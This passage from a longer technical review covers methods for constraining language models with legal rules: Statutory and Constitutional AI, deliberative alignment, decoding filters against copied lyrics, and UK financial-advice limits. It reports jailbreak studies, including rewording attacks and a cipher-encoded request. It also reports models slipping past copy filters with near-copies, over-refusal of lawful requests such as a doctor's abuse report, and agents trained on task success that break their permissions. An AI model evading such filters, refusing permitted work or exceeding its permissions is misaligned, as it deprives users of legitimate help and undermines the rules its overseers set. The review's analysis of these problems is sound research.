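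A less harmful revision is weak evidence that the model understood Article 226-13. When Bai and colleagues read their largest model's critiques, they found many of them inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful. Skipping the critique made no noticeable difference for large models, and neither did the number of principles on the list. Those models date from 2022, but a model can evidently improve an answer without getting the reasoning right.

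The choice of prompts also favoured Statutory AI. The team used only prompts that fitted one of the five themes, about 80% of the collection. The rest included requests about assisted murder, which French law forbids but none of the themes covers. Constitutional AI's broad principles can still be applied to such requests, so the paper calls the two methods complementary.

In the explanations quoted in the paper, the judges refer to "Statutory AI" by name, so they may have known which method produced each answer. The Gemini judge also tended to reward answers for citing the law, which is a matter of style as much as safety. However, the researchers regularly reviewed the judges' reasoning, and GPT-5 put less weight on style.

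Besides marking answers as harmful or not, the judges gave each one a comparison score of 0 or 1. An answer was supposed to get 0 if it was harmful, or if the revision had made it evasive or useless. For all twelve combinations of model, method and judge, the share of answers that scored 1 and the share still marked harmful add up to exactly 100%. The judges apparently gave a 1 to all the harmless answers and no others. If so, the score doesn't measure usefulness, because a bare refusal would have scored as well as a helpful reply.

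The experiment also had no separate test of over-blocking. Suppose a doctor at the same clinic asks the assistant to draft a report to the public prosecutor about a child who shows signs of abuse. The next article of the Code, 226-14, allows this, but it is not among the 14 articles selected. The researchers gave priority to articles that define an offence in general terms, so they could easily miss exceptions in neighbouring articles. A model given only Article 226-13 and told to check for even a minimal violation could well refuse to help the doctor. It might still draw on Article 226-14 from its training, but the prompt doesn't refer to that article.

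The judges decided whether answers were harmful, but nobody assessed whether they were lawful. Harm and illegality often coincide, but Article 226-13 binds only people who hold a secret through their position or work. Refusing to give a stranger a celebrity's home address may be wise, but this article probably doesn't require it.

Quoting the penalty could backfire. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, ran twelve models as company procurement chatbots and found that stating a penalty can turn a legal duty into a cost-benefit calculation that favours breaking the rule. A model revising its reply to a jailbreak has no profit to weigh against a €15,000 fine, but an agent told to cut costs might have savings to weigh against it.

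### From revised answers to trained weights

A developer can also use the critiques during training, so that the finished model doesn't need the articles or a second draft. This was the original purpose of Constitutional AI, but Delage and colleagues used only its first step.

Bai and colleagues began with a model trained only to be helpful, which would answer almost anything. They gave it 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and had it criticise and revise each answer four times, drawing on 16 principles. Then they fine-tuned a fresh model on the prompts and revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. This training data left out the critiques and principles, so for our clinic, the training example would be the receptionist's request followed directly by the polite refusal.

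The next phase used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers, A and B, to each prompt, and a feedback model used one principle to choose the better one. The label for the pair was *P*(A) / (*P*(A) + *P*(B)), where *P*(A) and *P*(B) are the probabilities the feedback model gave to the choices "A" and "B". A third model learned to predict these labels, along with human ratings of helpfulness, and its predictions became the score. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human judgments of harm.

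With too much of this training, the model became harsh or added soothing boilerplate, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its replies to provocative prompts. A model trained this way on Article 226-13 might similarly learn to recite the article whenever someone mentions a patient.

Delage and colleagues leave fine-tuning on their revised answers to future work, but it would not be difficult. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) did the same with principles derived from human reasons and values, fine-tuning an early Mistral model on each prompt and its revised answer.

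### Reasoning over written rules

Constitutional AI trains a model to behave as if it knew the rules, but never teaches it their text. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that does, which the company used for its o-series reasoning models. These models write out a chain of thought before they answer. The training has four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
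2. Put the relevant safety rules in the system prompt and collect the model's reasoning and answers. Use a second model that can read the rules to filter out poor examples, and then delete the rules from the prompts.
3. Fine-tune the model on what remains. Since the reasoning still discusses the rules but the prompt no longer contains them, the model has to learn their content.
4. Use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, with the second model giving the scores.

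In OpenAI's published example, a user asks in a simple cipher how to take payments for a pornographic website without the police tracing them. The model decodes the message and reasons that running such a site may be legal, but the user wants help evading the police. It recalls the policy against facilitating wrongdoing and refuses. According to OpenAI, o1 resisted more jailbreaks and refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-4o.

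The alternative is to put all the rules in every prompt. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) points out that this makes prompts long and answers slow, and that the model may still overlook the relevant rule. OpenAI's rules are company policies, but a developer could follow the same four steps with a statute.

Detailed rules don't suit every model, though. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, compared a long code of safety rules with a short rule plus a few illustrative cases. (The title uses "statutes" as a metaphor for the safety rules.) They attacked each model with a program that keeps rewording a harmful request until it succeeds. With the long code in the prompt, 78% of attacks succeeded against LLaMA-3-8B, which isn't specially trained to reason, up from 44% with no rules. Against Deepthought-8B, a reasoning model,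 the code reduced the success rate from 84% to 56%. The short rule with cases worked better than the code on both models, with success rates of 72% and 48%. The code also made all the models less helpful with safe requests.

Training on the two kinds of material narrowed the differences. Attacks on LLaMA succeeded 38% of the time after training on reasoning about the code and 30% after training on reasoning about cases, while the rate for Deepthought stayed near 80% with either. The models are small and the training set had only 500 examples, so the results may not carry over to current models. They suggest that a developer working from the Penal Code should try adding court decisions before adding more articles.

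### Training on legal rules

In *Safety Compliance*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the text of two EU laws, the AI Act and the GDPR. They split each law into its smallest clauses and attached to each clause the headings and provisions above it. DeepSeek-V3.1 then generated two cases for each clause, one that the law prohibits and one that it permits. This produced 1,684 cases for the AI Act and 1,012 for the GDPR, half for training and half for testing.

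The model they trained, Compliance Reasoner, started as Qwen3-8B. It first learned to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning about the cases, and then went through reinforcement learning. For each case it wrote five answers, each ending in "prohibited" or "permitted", and received the reward

*R* = *F* × (*V* + 1/9)

where *F* is 1 if the answer has the right format and *V* is 1 if the verdict matches the label, and both are otherwise 0. A correct, well-formed answer earns 10/9, a wrong but well-formed one 1/9, and a badly formed one nothing. The training method, GRPO, compares each reward with the average of its group and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If three of five well-formed answers are right, the average is 0.71 and the standard deviation 0.49, so each right answer gets about +0.8 and each wrong one about −1.2. Training then makes the right ones more likely. If all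 five agree, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the case.

The table shows the share of test cases that each model classified correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | EU AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 56.4% | 65.4% |
| Compliance Reasoner after imitation | 63.7% | 75.7% |
| Compliance Reasoner after reinforcement learning | 66.9% | 77.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 59.0% | 64.0% |
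| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 48.3% | 48.2% |

Most of the gain came from imitation. The figure for DeepSeek-V3.1 is odd because that model wrote the cases and still could not reliably classify them. Each label records the verdict DeepSeek was told to illustrate, and the case it wrote may not always match. Three PhD students rated 50 cases per law for coherence, relevance and fit with the legislation, and gave high marks, but the paper does not report a check of the verdicts. Compliance Reasoner may therefore have learned partly how DeepSeek writes a "prohibited" case, which would be little help with a real one.

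Compliance Reasoner is also only a checker that classifies descriptions of conduct. The experiment does not show that it would refuse to write the receptionist's email. A deployer could use it as an external filter, or a developer could use its verdicts to train another model, but it is wrong on about a third of AI Act cases.

Of the 2026 work, *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues) comes closest to putting legal rules into the model that writes the answers. It uses the American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers, the CFA Institute's code for investment professionals and a similar medical code. These professional codes are not statutes, but they cover some of the same subjects, including confidentiality and unsuitable investment advice.

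The method uses two copies of one model. The teacher has the code in its prompt and the student does not. A stronger model invents requests that would break the code, and the student answers them. At each token of its answer, let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the student gives to token *i*, and *q*ᵢ the probability that the teacher gives to it. Training reduces

Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

which is zero when the two agree. Suppose someone asks our bank's chatbot which fund to buy, and the student starts its reply with "Buy" with probability 0.6 where the teacher would do so with probability 0.01. That token alone adds about 2.5 to the sum (with natural logarithms), so training pushes its probability down sharply. A token that the student hardly ever chooses adds almost nothing.

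On one set of unsafe financial requests, the average harmfulness of Qwen2.5-7B's answers fell from 4.3 to 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. The model still fully answered 99.3% of safe financial requests, compared with 99.9% before training. Ordinary fine-tuning on model answers cut that share to 85.6%.

Wu and colleagues also compared training with leaving the rules in the prompt, using a general safety policy based on NIST guidance. The original model complied with 31.5% of harmful requests and jailbreaks, compared with 19.3% when the policy was in the prompt and 7.0% after training. The trained model fully answered 88.8% of harmless requests that merely look dangerous, compared with 85.2% for the prompted model and 94.4% for the original. The tests covered only single questions, so they don't show whether the effect lasts through a long conversation. Still, this is fairly good evidence that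 a developer with access to the weights can get better results from training than from a prompt.

*LegalOne* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model statutes and legal reasoning, which makes it better at legal questions but does not directly restrict its output. *Closing the Loop* proposes rewarding a model whenever its conclusion is verified against a formal version of the law. This would avoid noisy labels like those in the Compliance Reasoner data, but the model would learn any mistake in the formal version.

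### Keeping the constraint up to date

When a law changes, a deployer using Statutory AI can replace the article in its dictionary the same day. Retraining takes longer, but it can take little compute for a small model. Wu and colleagues needed about ten GPU-hours for a model with seven billion parameters. Retraining becomes harder when customers need different combinations of rules. *Compliance2LoRA* (2026) notes that *n* policies have 2ⁿ possible subsets, so ten policies could require 1,024 separately trained models. It instead uses a network that generates a small add-on to the model's weights for whichever subset a deployer selects.

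Later training can also undo a constraint. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) trained agents on tasks that limited what they were permitted to do. The original model completed the task within its permissions in 72.9% of attempts. Training that rewarded only task success lowered this rate to 25.0%, while training that also penalized each violation raised it to 91.7%. A program could check those permissions exactly, but a penalty for breaching Article 226-13 would depend on a model's interpretation of the article.

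### Which reading the model learns

In Constitutional AI, a model interprets the rule twice, once when it criticises an answer and again when it chooses between two answers. He et al. point out that neither step checks whether the rule applies to the conversation. Statutory AI's classifier does this roughly. The five judge models used by He et al. often disagreed about rules from Claude's constitution. On two of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than 85% of conversations. A developer who uses a different feedback model may therefore train a different rule into the weights from the same written principle.

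The judges' tendency to read rules broadly also varied from rule to rule. To measure it, the team asked each judge for one verdict with no instructions, one under a narrow reading and one under a broad reading. Where the narrow and broad verdicts differed, they checked which one the uninstructed verdict matched. Most of the judges read a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly.

Besides telling the judges how to interpret a rule, He and colleagues tried making the rule itself more precise, as government agencies do when they issue regulations to clarify vague statutes. They had one model judge conversations under each of the twelve interpretive strategies and selected those where at least four of the twelve judgments differed from the majority. A second model then proposed rewordings of the rule, and they carried the version that produced the least disagreement into the next round.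 In a variant, they trained the second model by reinforcement learning, rewarding both agreement among the judgments and closeness to the original wording.

Small edits reduced disagreement on a rule about threats to humanity from 0.413 to 0.033, on the same entropy measure as before, where an eleven-to-one split scores 0.41. Disagreement on the other four rules fell by at least 70%. But one of the rewritten rules originally required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, and now requires only that it not "promote or condone" them. A reply about the weather satisfies the new version but arguably breaks the original. Most of the seven people who compared the selected versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but a lawyer would probably call this change substantial, since it turns a duty to speak into a prohibition. The paper acknowledges that readers can agree on what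 a rule means without understanding it as its author intended.

A company can't reword the Penal Code, but it can write internal guidance on how its models should apply an article and have a lawyer approve it. For criminal statutes, that guidance should favour a narrow reading, because Article 111-4 of the Code requires courts to interpret criminal law strictly and not extend an offence to conduct its wording doesn't cover. The words "even minimally" in the Statutory AI critique prompt encourage models to read the articles broadly, as they already tend to do with rules. Replacing those two words with an instruction to read the article narrowly, and adding Article 226-14, would probably help the doctor with her report. It might also let through a few more harmful answers, because some of the harm that the broad prompt catches isn't a crime under any of the 14 articles.

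## Copyright and the blocking of copied text during generation

Copyright law forbids people to reproduce protected text without permission, unless an exception applies. A program can check a reply for copying by comparing it word for word with the protected work, so this seems like the easiest legal prohibition to turn into an output constraint. The comparison works well only for long, exact copies, such as the full lyrics of a pop song. It starts to fail when the copy differs by a word, or when the law allows the quotation.

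### The lyrics agreement

In October 2023 the music publishers Concord, Universal and ABKCO sued Anthropic over the lyrics of 500 songs. They objected to Anthropic copying the lyrics for training and to Claude reciting them to users. They asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case is pending. The injunction would have required Anthropic to keep its existing safeguards against reciting lyrics and to stop training new models on the publishers' songs.

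The two sides settled the first of these requests. Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), which Judge Eumi Lee approved on 2 January 2025, calls the safeguards "Guardrails" and sets these terms:

- Anthropic keeps the guardrails on its current models and products, and applies consistent ones to the text input and output of new models and products.
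- It may change them as long as they don't become materially less effective.
- While the case lasts, the publishers can report in writing that lyrics are getting through. Anthropic must investigate, then explain when and how it will fix the problem or say clearly that it won't.
- The publishers can go back to the judge, who can enforce the agreement.

Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing. The agreement does not specify a technique or a maximum failure rate, so it leaves open whether a rise from one leaked lyric in 10,000 requests to one in 5,000 would be a breach. The publishers can complain about partial lyrics and works derived from the lyrics, as well as exact copies.

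In *Declaration of Jared Kaplan in Support of Defendant's Opposition* (2024), Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan gave the company's sworn account of its guardrails. He said that Claude's constitution had a principle against copyright infringement, that fine-tuning taught the model not to recite protected text, and that filters covered the 500 songs. Most of the technical detail is blacked out in the public version, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the filters act during decoding. Kaplan also said that the publishers had reported no new leaks since Anthropic strengthened the guardrails. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) asserts that Claude gave the publishers' investigators verbatim or near-verbatim lyrics to all 499 songs now in the case. The two statements may well describe different periods.

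The agreement left the dispute about training open. In March 2025 Lee refused to bar Anthropic from training on the lyrics. Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters that she thought the publishers were asking her to define a market for training licences before anyone had settled whether such training is *fair use*, the American exception for copying that serves certain purposes. In 2026 both sides asked her to decide central issues without a trial. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), Anthropic argues that the training was fair use and that the person who prompts Claude for lyrics, often the publishers' own agent, is the infringer.

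EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reported that Judge Lee heard arguments on 21 October 2026 without ruling. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer': Fair Use Fight Irks Anthropic Judge* reported that at a later hearing she complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue. An engineer writing a filter for this case would lack the same information. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reported that in a separate suit over more than 20,000 songs, a federal judge dismissed the publishers' claims but allowed them to try again.

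### GEMA v. OpenAI

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and composers. The case concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". GEMA argued that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics and could reproduce them almost verbatim, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*.

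Under LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the official text of the judgment, comparing the original lyrics with the model's reply to a plain prompt can be enough to show memorisation. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* explains that the court dismissed as irrelevant OpenAI's point that a model stores probabilities and no plain text, because the lyrics can be retrieved from those values. OpenAI also relied on the exception for *text and data mining*, the automated analysis of large collections of works. Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (2025) reports that the court held that this exception may cover the preparation of training data but not the training itself.

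The court therefore found one copy in the model and another in the reply, and an output constraint can only prevent the second. If OpenAI blocked every line of "Atemlos", the song would still be in the weights, and in the Munich court's view OpenAI would still infringe by storing the model on servers in Germany. To avoid this, a developer would have to obtain a licence or stop the model from memorising the song. Kaplan argued that removing even 500 songs from Anthropic's training data would be very burdensome, because lyrics appear all over the internet.

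The judgment is not final. An appeal to the Munich Higher Regional Court was still pending on 31 July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de. That day the regional court also ruled largely in GEMA's favour against Suno, a company whose AI generates music.

### Removing forbidden tokens

A company that only needs to stop the recital can use constrained decoding, which gives forbidden tokens a probability of zero while the model is writing. The other probabilities must then add up to 1 again, so an allowed token *i* with the original probability *p*ᵢ gets the new probability

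*p*′ᵢ = *p*ᵢ / Σ *p*ⱼ

where the sum runs over all the allowed tokens *j*.

Suppose that "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" were still under copyright and an engineer had banned the line "How I wonder what you are". The model has written "How I wonder what you" and assigns the next word a probability of 0.99 for "are", 0.006 for "were" and 0.004 for "do". The ban removes "are". Rescaling the other two probabilities to sum to 1 raises "were" to 0.006/0.01 = 0.6 and "do" to 0.4, so the model will usually write "How I wonder what you were".

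These numbers are invented but plausible. A passage quoted in Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* describes the probabilities of tokens in memorised text as "often close to 100%". In such cases, the rescaling multiplies the other tokens' tiny probabilities a hundredfold, and the model picks among words it would otherwise almost never choose.

The program must also detect when "are" is forbidden, since the word is harmless almost everywhere else. It can do this with a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them. The state is the number of words of the banned line that the model has just written. "How" moves the automaton from state 0 to state 1, "I" moves it to state 2, and so on. In state 5 the automaton forbids "are". A word that doesn't continue the line sends it back to state 0, or to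 state 1 if the word is "How". One automaton can track thousands of banned lines at once, and the program can work out in advance which tokens each state allows, so the check adds little time.

In practice the automaton has to track characters rather than tokens, because a model may be able to produce "wonder" either as one token or as "won" followed by "der", and banning one sequence would still allow the other. Capital letters and punctuation cause similar problems.

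An automaton is enough for a list of banned lyrics, but it can't follow structures that nest to any depth, such as brackets inside brackets, because it would need a new state for each level. A program can follow such structures with a *grammar*, a set of rules for building valid texts out of parts that may contain further parts of the same kind, and a stack that records which brackets are still open. Developers mostly use grammars to require a format, for example to ensure that an agent's tool call is valid JSON, a common data format. Requiring a format is useful when a form has a fixed set of permitted answers.

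### How masking distorts the output

Removing tokens one step at a time guarantees that the banned string never appears, but it also changes how likely the model is to write each permitted text. Suppose a user asks for a song's lyrics. The model chooses token A and starts reciting with probability 0.9, or chooses token B and offers a summary with probability 0.1. The constraint forbids 99% of the probability mass that follows A and none of what follows B.

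At the first step neither token is forbidden, so the model picks A 90% of the time. At the second step the mask removes the forbidden continuations, and the model has to choose from those that hold the remaining 1% of the probability.

Under the model's own distribution, the allowed replies that start with A have a total probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and those that start with B have 0.1. The share of allowed replies that start with A should therefore be 0.009/0.109, or about 8%. Masking produces such replies about eleven times as often, because it blocks most of A's continuations (99% by probability) only after A has been chosen.

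The general correction is to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, left to itself, would finish the text without breaking the rule. If *a*ᵢ is that chance for token *i*, the correct probability is

*p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ / Σ *p*ⱼ*a*ⱼ

In the example, *a* is 0.01 for A and 1 for B. Computing *a*ᵢ exactly would require adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation, and there are far too many of them.

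*Rejection sampling* avoids the calculation. The model writes a whole reply without any mask, and if the reply contains a banned string, the program discards it and starts again. The accepted replies have exactly the right distribution. In the example this takes about nine attempts on average (1/0.109), which is tolerable for an email. If 99.9% of replies were forbidden, the average would be a thousand.

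The method in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts by assuming that every continuation is allowed. Whenever it reaches a forbidden one, it subtracts that continuation's probability from its estimate of *a* for all the tokens that led there. The estimates converge on the true values, but this can take many samples for each new prompt.

*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that writes several drafts side by side. At every step, the program multiplies each draft's weight by the share of probability that survived the mask. From time to time it copies heavy drafts and drops light ones. With 1,000 drafts in the example, about 900 would start with A and 100 with B. After the second step, each A draft weighs 0.01 and each B draft weighs 1, so the A drafts have a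 combined weight of 9 out of 109, which is the correct 8%. A company would use far fewer drafts and accept a less accurate result.

The distortion is small for most bans, because *a* is close to 1 for every token when the forbidden continuations make up a tiny part of what the model might write. Memorised lyrics are close to the worst case, because the banned text has nearly all the probability. The little that remains after A probably consists largely of altered versions of the song, such as "How I wonder what you were". Exact sampling would make these rarer but would not remove them, because the ban permits them.

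### MemFree and near-copies

The best-known use of this technique against copying is *MemFree decoding*, which Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues introduced in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022). It bans every sequence of *n* tokens that occurs in the model's training data, so nobody has to list the protected works. Each time the model generates a token, the program checks whether that token and the previous *n* − 1 tokens form a sequence in the training data. If they do, the model has to generate a different token.

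Training data is too large to search in full at every step, so MemFree uses a *Bloom filter*. This is a long row of bits, all zero at first. To store a sequence, the program runs it through several *hash functions*, each of which turns it into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a sequence, it checks whether all of its bits are 1. A stored sequence always passes this check, so the filter never misses a copy. A new sequence may pass by accident if other entries happen to have set the same bits. With *m* bits, *k* hash functions and *N* stored sequences, this happens with a probability of roughly

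(1 − e^(−*kN*/*m*))^*k*

A Bloom filter that uses ten bits per sequence and seven hash functions has a false-positive rate of about 0.8%, and it can store a billion sequences in 1.25 gigabytes. In a reply of 500 tokens, the filter would wrongly reject about four of the model's choices, and each rejection would usually change only the wording.

MemFree is a hard constraint that prevents any sequence of *n* tokens from the training data from appearing in the output. Ippolito and colleagues built it largely to show how little this guarantee does to prevent copying. The models still produced text that closely followed the training data, with small changes wherever the filter had intervened. If *n* is ten, a model can satisfy the filter by changing about one token in ten. Models also reproduced memorised text with inexact matches when the style of the prompt, such as its capitalisation, was changed,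 and sometimes even when the prompt was left as it was. The models in the Taboo experiment got around their banned words in much the same way.

MemFree also blocks text that anyone may copy, because training data contains a great deal of it. Our bank's chatbot could not quote section 19 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act* to a customer if the statute was in its training data, which it almost certainly was. Checking output only against a list of protected works would avoid this, but someone would have to supply the works. Kaplan complained that the publishers claimed millions of songs, kept changing the catalogue and refused to provide the exact lyrics.

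### What newer methods achieve

*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) can offer a stronger guarantee about long quotations than earlier work. It also uses a Bloom filter, but applies it to a finished draft. When the filter finds a quotation above a set length, a model rewrites that passage and the program checks it again. If repeated rewrites don't remove the quotation, the system can refuse to answer. Rewriting a whole passage tends to produce better prose than forcing the model to change words mid-sentence, and it may move the text further from the original. The guarantee still covers only long exact quotations.

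*CopyBench* (2024) tested models for copying that leaves no matching strings, such as a story that reuses the events and characters of a novel. Methods that act while the model writes, including MemFree, reduced literal copying but had little effect on this kind. Such a story may well infringe, but a filter that compares strings would not detect it.

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, dispense with string comparison altogether. They compare the model with a hypothetical "safe" model that never saw the protected work. If *p*(*y*) is the probability that the real model writes reply *y*, and *s*(*y*) is the probability that the safe model does, they require

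*p*(*y*) ≤ 2^*k* × *s*(*y*)

for every *y*, where *k* is a small number. A model that never saw a song will almost never write its chorus by chance, so the real model may not do so either. The same applies to a chorus with one word changed, which MemFree would let through.

To build such a model, they split the training data so that each work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. They then give each reply the lower of the two models' probabilities and rescale the results so that they sum to 1. If the first model has memorized a song and would recite it with probability 0.99, but the second would do so with probability 0.000001, the combined model uses 0.000001 before rescaling.

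This definition comes closer to what copyright law forbids, which is copying rather than resemblance as such. Two songwriters who independently write the same line don't infringe each other's rights. In practice, the training data is hard to split cleanly. A famous song appears on lyrics sites, in reviews and in forum posts, and if copies end up in both halves, both models may memorise it. The definition also doesn't account for copyright exceptions, so it would suppress a lawful quotation as readily as an unlawful one.

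### Which rules fit a string test

A string test can implement a legal rule when the characters alone determine whether an output is forbidden, regardless of who asks for it or why. Bans on printing listed account numbers meet this condition, as do bans on particular names, like the one in ChatGPT. A court order that lists songs nearly meets it, but may not specify how much of a song must be copied to break the order. LG München I (2026), the judgment against Suno, forbids the company to reproduce five songs and the chorus of a sixth "in whole or in part", with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. An engineer enforcing a similar order for lyrics would need to pick a minimum length for a match. A ten-word minimum would let through a famous seven-word hook, while a three-word minimum would block many unrelated love songs that happen to share a phrase.

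American courts ask whether the defendant copied the work and whether the result is *substantially similar* to its protected expression. This test sets no word limit either. The publishers cite a Supreme Court case in which 300 words from a manuscript of more than 200,000 were too many. Measuring similarity more loosely, for example by blocking anything within a few edits of a protected line, would not solve the problem, because it would catch parodies as well as "How I wonder what you were". In 1994 the Supreme Court held that the rap group 2 Live Crew's parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman" could be fair use, even though it took the song's opening line.

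Fair use depends on four factors, which a court weighs together:

| Factor | What the court considers | What a string comparison reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | Whether it has a new purpose and whether it is commercial | Nothing |
| Nature of the work | Whether it is creative or mainly factual | Nothing, unless someone has labelled the work |
| Amount used | How much of the work, and how important a part | The length but not the importance |
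| Effect on the market | Whether such copying, if widespread, would harm sales or licences | Nothing |

A critic might ask an assistant to insert two lines of a chorus into her review, and the owner of a karaoke bar might ask for the same two lines to put on a screen. The critic has a good argument for fair use and the owner probably doesn't, but the assistant's output is the same. European law raises the same difficulty, since it allows quotation for purposes such as criticism or review only as far as the purpose requires. The publishers say they license lyrics to other AI companies, so one chatbot could lawfully output a chorus that another could not. Even the parties to a lawsuit may not know which uses are lawful. At the October hearing Lee suggested that "mash-up" lyrics produced by AI might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*,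 while the publishers call Claude's mashups unlicensed commercial remixes in their motion.

A company can avoid these questions by forbidding more than the law does. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's instructions to Claude Fable 5.1, which forbid reproducing lyrics "in whole or in part". This rules out the critic's two lines. The instructions also cover lines that a user pastes in one at a time and describes as her own, so a songwriter who wants help with her second verse may get a refusal.

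Anthropic's one exception is for songs and poems first published before 1929. This cutoff no longer matches the law, although a date seems like a condition a program can check. American copyright in published works of that period lasts 95 years, so works from 1929 and 1930 were free to copy by 2026. In Germany, protection lasts until 70 years after the author's death, so Brecht's words for "Mack the Knife", from 1928, are protected there at least until the end of 2026, even though they fall within Anthropic's exception.

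A more accurate approach would use a hard constraint only to block long exact passages from a list of protected songs, where fair use is least likely to apply. A model or a person would judge shorter quotations and altered versions, taking the user's purpose into account. The company would still have to choose how long a passage must be for the hard constraint to block it, and it would mostly have to take the user's word for the purpose.

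## UK limits on financial advice and the filters that enforce them

Nobody can list every sentence that amounts to investment advice, so a bank can't check its chatbot's replies against a fixed text, as a filter for song lyrics can. It has to check what the replies mean, usually with an external filter. Building one starts with deciding which answers count as advice, and under UK law that depends on the company.

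### Advice, guidance and targeted support

The general prohibition in section 19 covers "regulated activities", which are listed in the Regulated Activities Order 2001. Under article 53, advising on investments means advising an investor or potential investor on the merits of buying, selling, holding or otherwise dealing in a *particular* investment. The article does not cover "Shares have usually beaten cash over long periods", which is not about a particular investment, or "The Cautious Fund charges 0.3% a year", which does not give a view on the fund's merits.

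Since 2018, most firms that already hold an authorisation have faced a narrower test, under which they only need permission to advise if they make a *personal recommendation*. This is a recommendation to deal in a particular investment that the firm either presents as suitable for the person or bases on their circumstances. A recommendation issued only to the public doesn't count. If a chatbot told everyone who asked that the Cautious Fund was a good buy this year, this would probably be regulated advice from an unlicensed start-up, while an authorised bank could argue that it had not considered anyone's circumstances.

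A firm that makes a personal recommendation must check that it suits the customer by asking about her finances, her aims and how much she could afford to lose. This makes advice expensive. Only about 9% of UK consumers use it, according to *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for the FCA's board. Everyone else has to rely on *guidance*, which gives information or narrows down the options without making a personal recommendation.

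*Targeted support*, a regime that opened in April 2026, falls between the two. It lets firms with the right permission make recommendations to groups of customers who share characteristics. The bank might define a group as customers within ten years of retirement whose whole pension is in shares, and decide in advance what to suggest to them. Its chatbot then only has to establish whether a customer belongs to the group. This suits software because the conditions are mostly database fields and a lawyer can approve the wording beforehand. A chatbot that also adjusts the suggestion to the customer's mortgage and her husband's income is probably making a personal recommendation again.

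### One pension question, three answers

Suppose a 58-year-old customer has a £90,000 pension, all in the bank's Growth Fund. She tells the chatbot that she wants to retire at 65 and couldn't afford a big loss, then asks whether she should move it to the Cautious Fund.

| Answer | Status |
|---|---|
| "The Growth Fund holds about 90% shares and the Cautious Fund about 30%. Shares can fall sharply in a bad year but have tended to grow more over long periods. Pension Wise, a free government service, can talk you through your options." | Guidance |
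| "With seven years to go, many people in your position would want less in shares than you have. The Cautious Fund holds about 30%." | In doubt |
| "As you plan to retire at 65 and can't afford a big loss, you should move your £90,000 into the Cautious Fund." | Personal recommendation |

The answer in question contains no instruction, and both of its sentences could be true, but it refers to the customer's circumstances, implies that her present fund is wrong for her and names only one alternative. Under the FCA's guidance on the scope of regulation, facts can have the force of a recommendation, depending on how someone selects and presents them. A bank could argue that it never told her to do anything, but she could reply that she had asked a yes-or-no question and the answer clearly meant yes.

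Lawyers could disagree about this answer, but a filter must either pass or block it. A bank without permission to advise would be wise to block it.

### Chatbots outside the FCA's remit

The same customer could ask ChatGPT her question. International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* reports the FCA's view that general-purpose chatbots are not regulated, but that tools set up specifically to provide financial advice would probably fall within its remit. On this view, the recommendation to move £90,000 would be regulated if it came from a pension-advice app but not if it came from a general assistant, even if the same model wrote both.

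Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, disputes the FCA's claim that users of widely available models are not receiving regulated financial advice. He is a solicitor, and his firm tested the claim by asking several of these models for financial advice. He thinks the claim "deserves serious scrutiny", but accepts that there are genuine legal complications.

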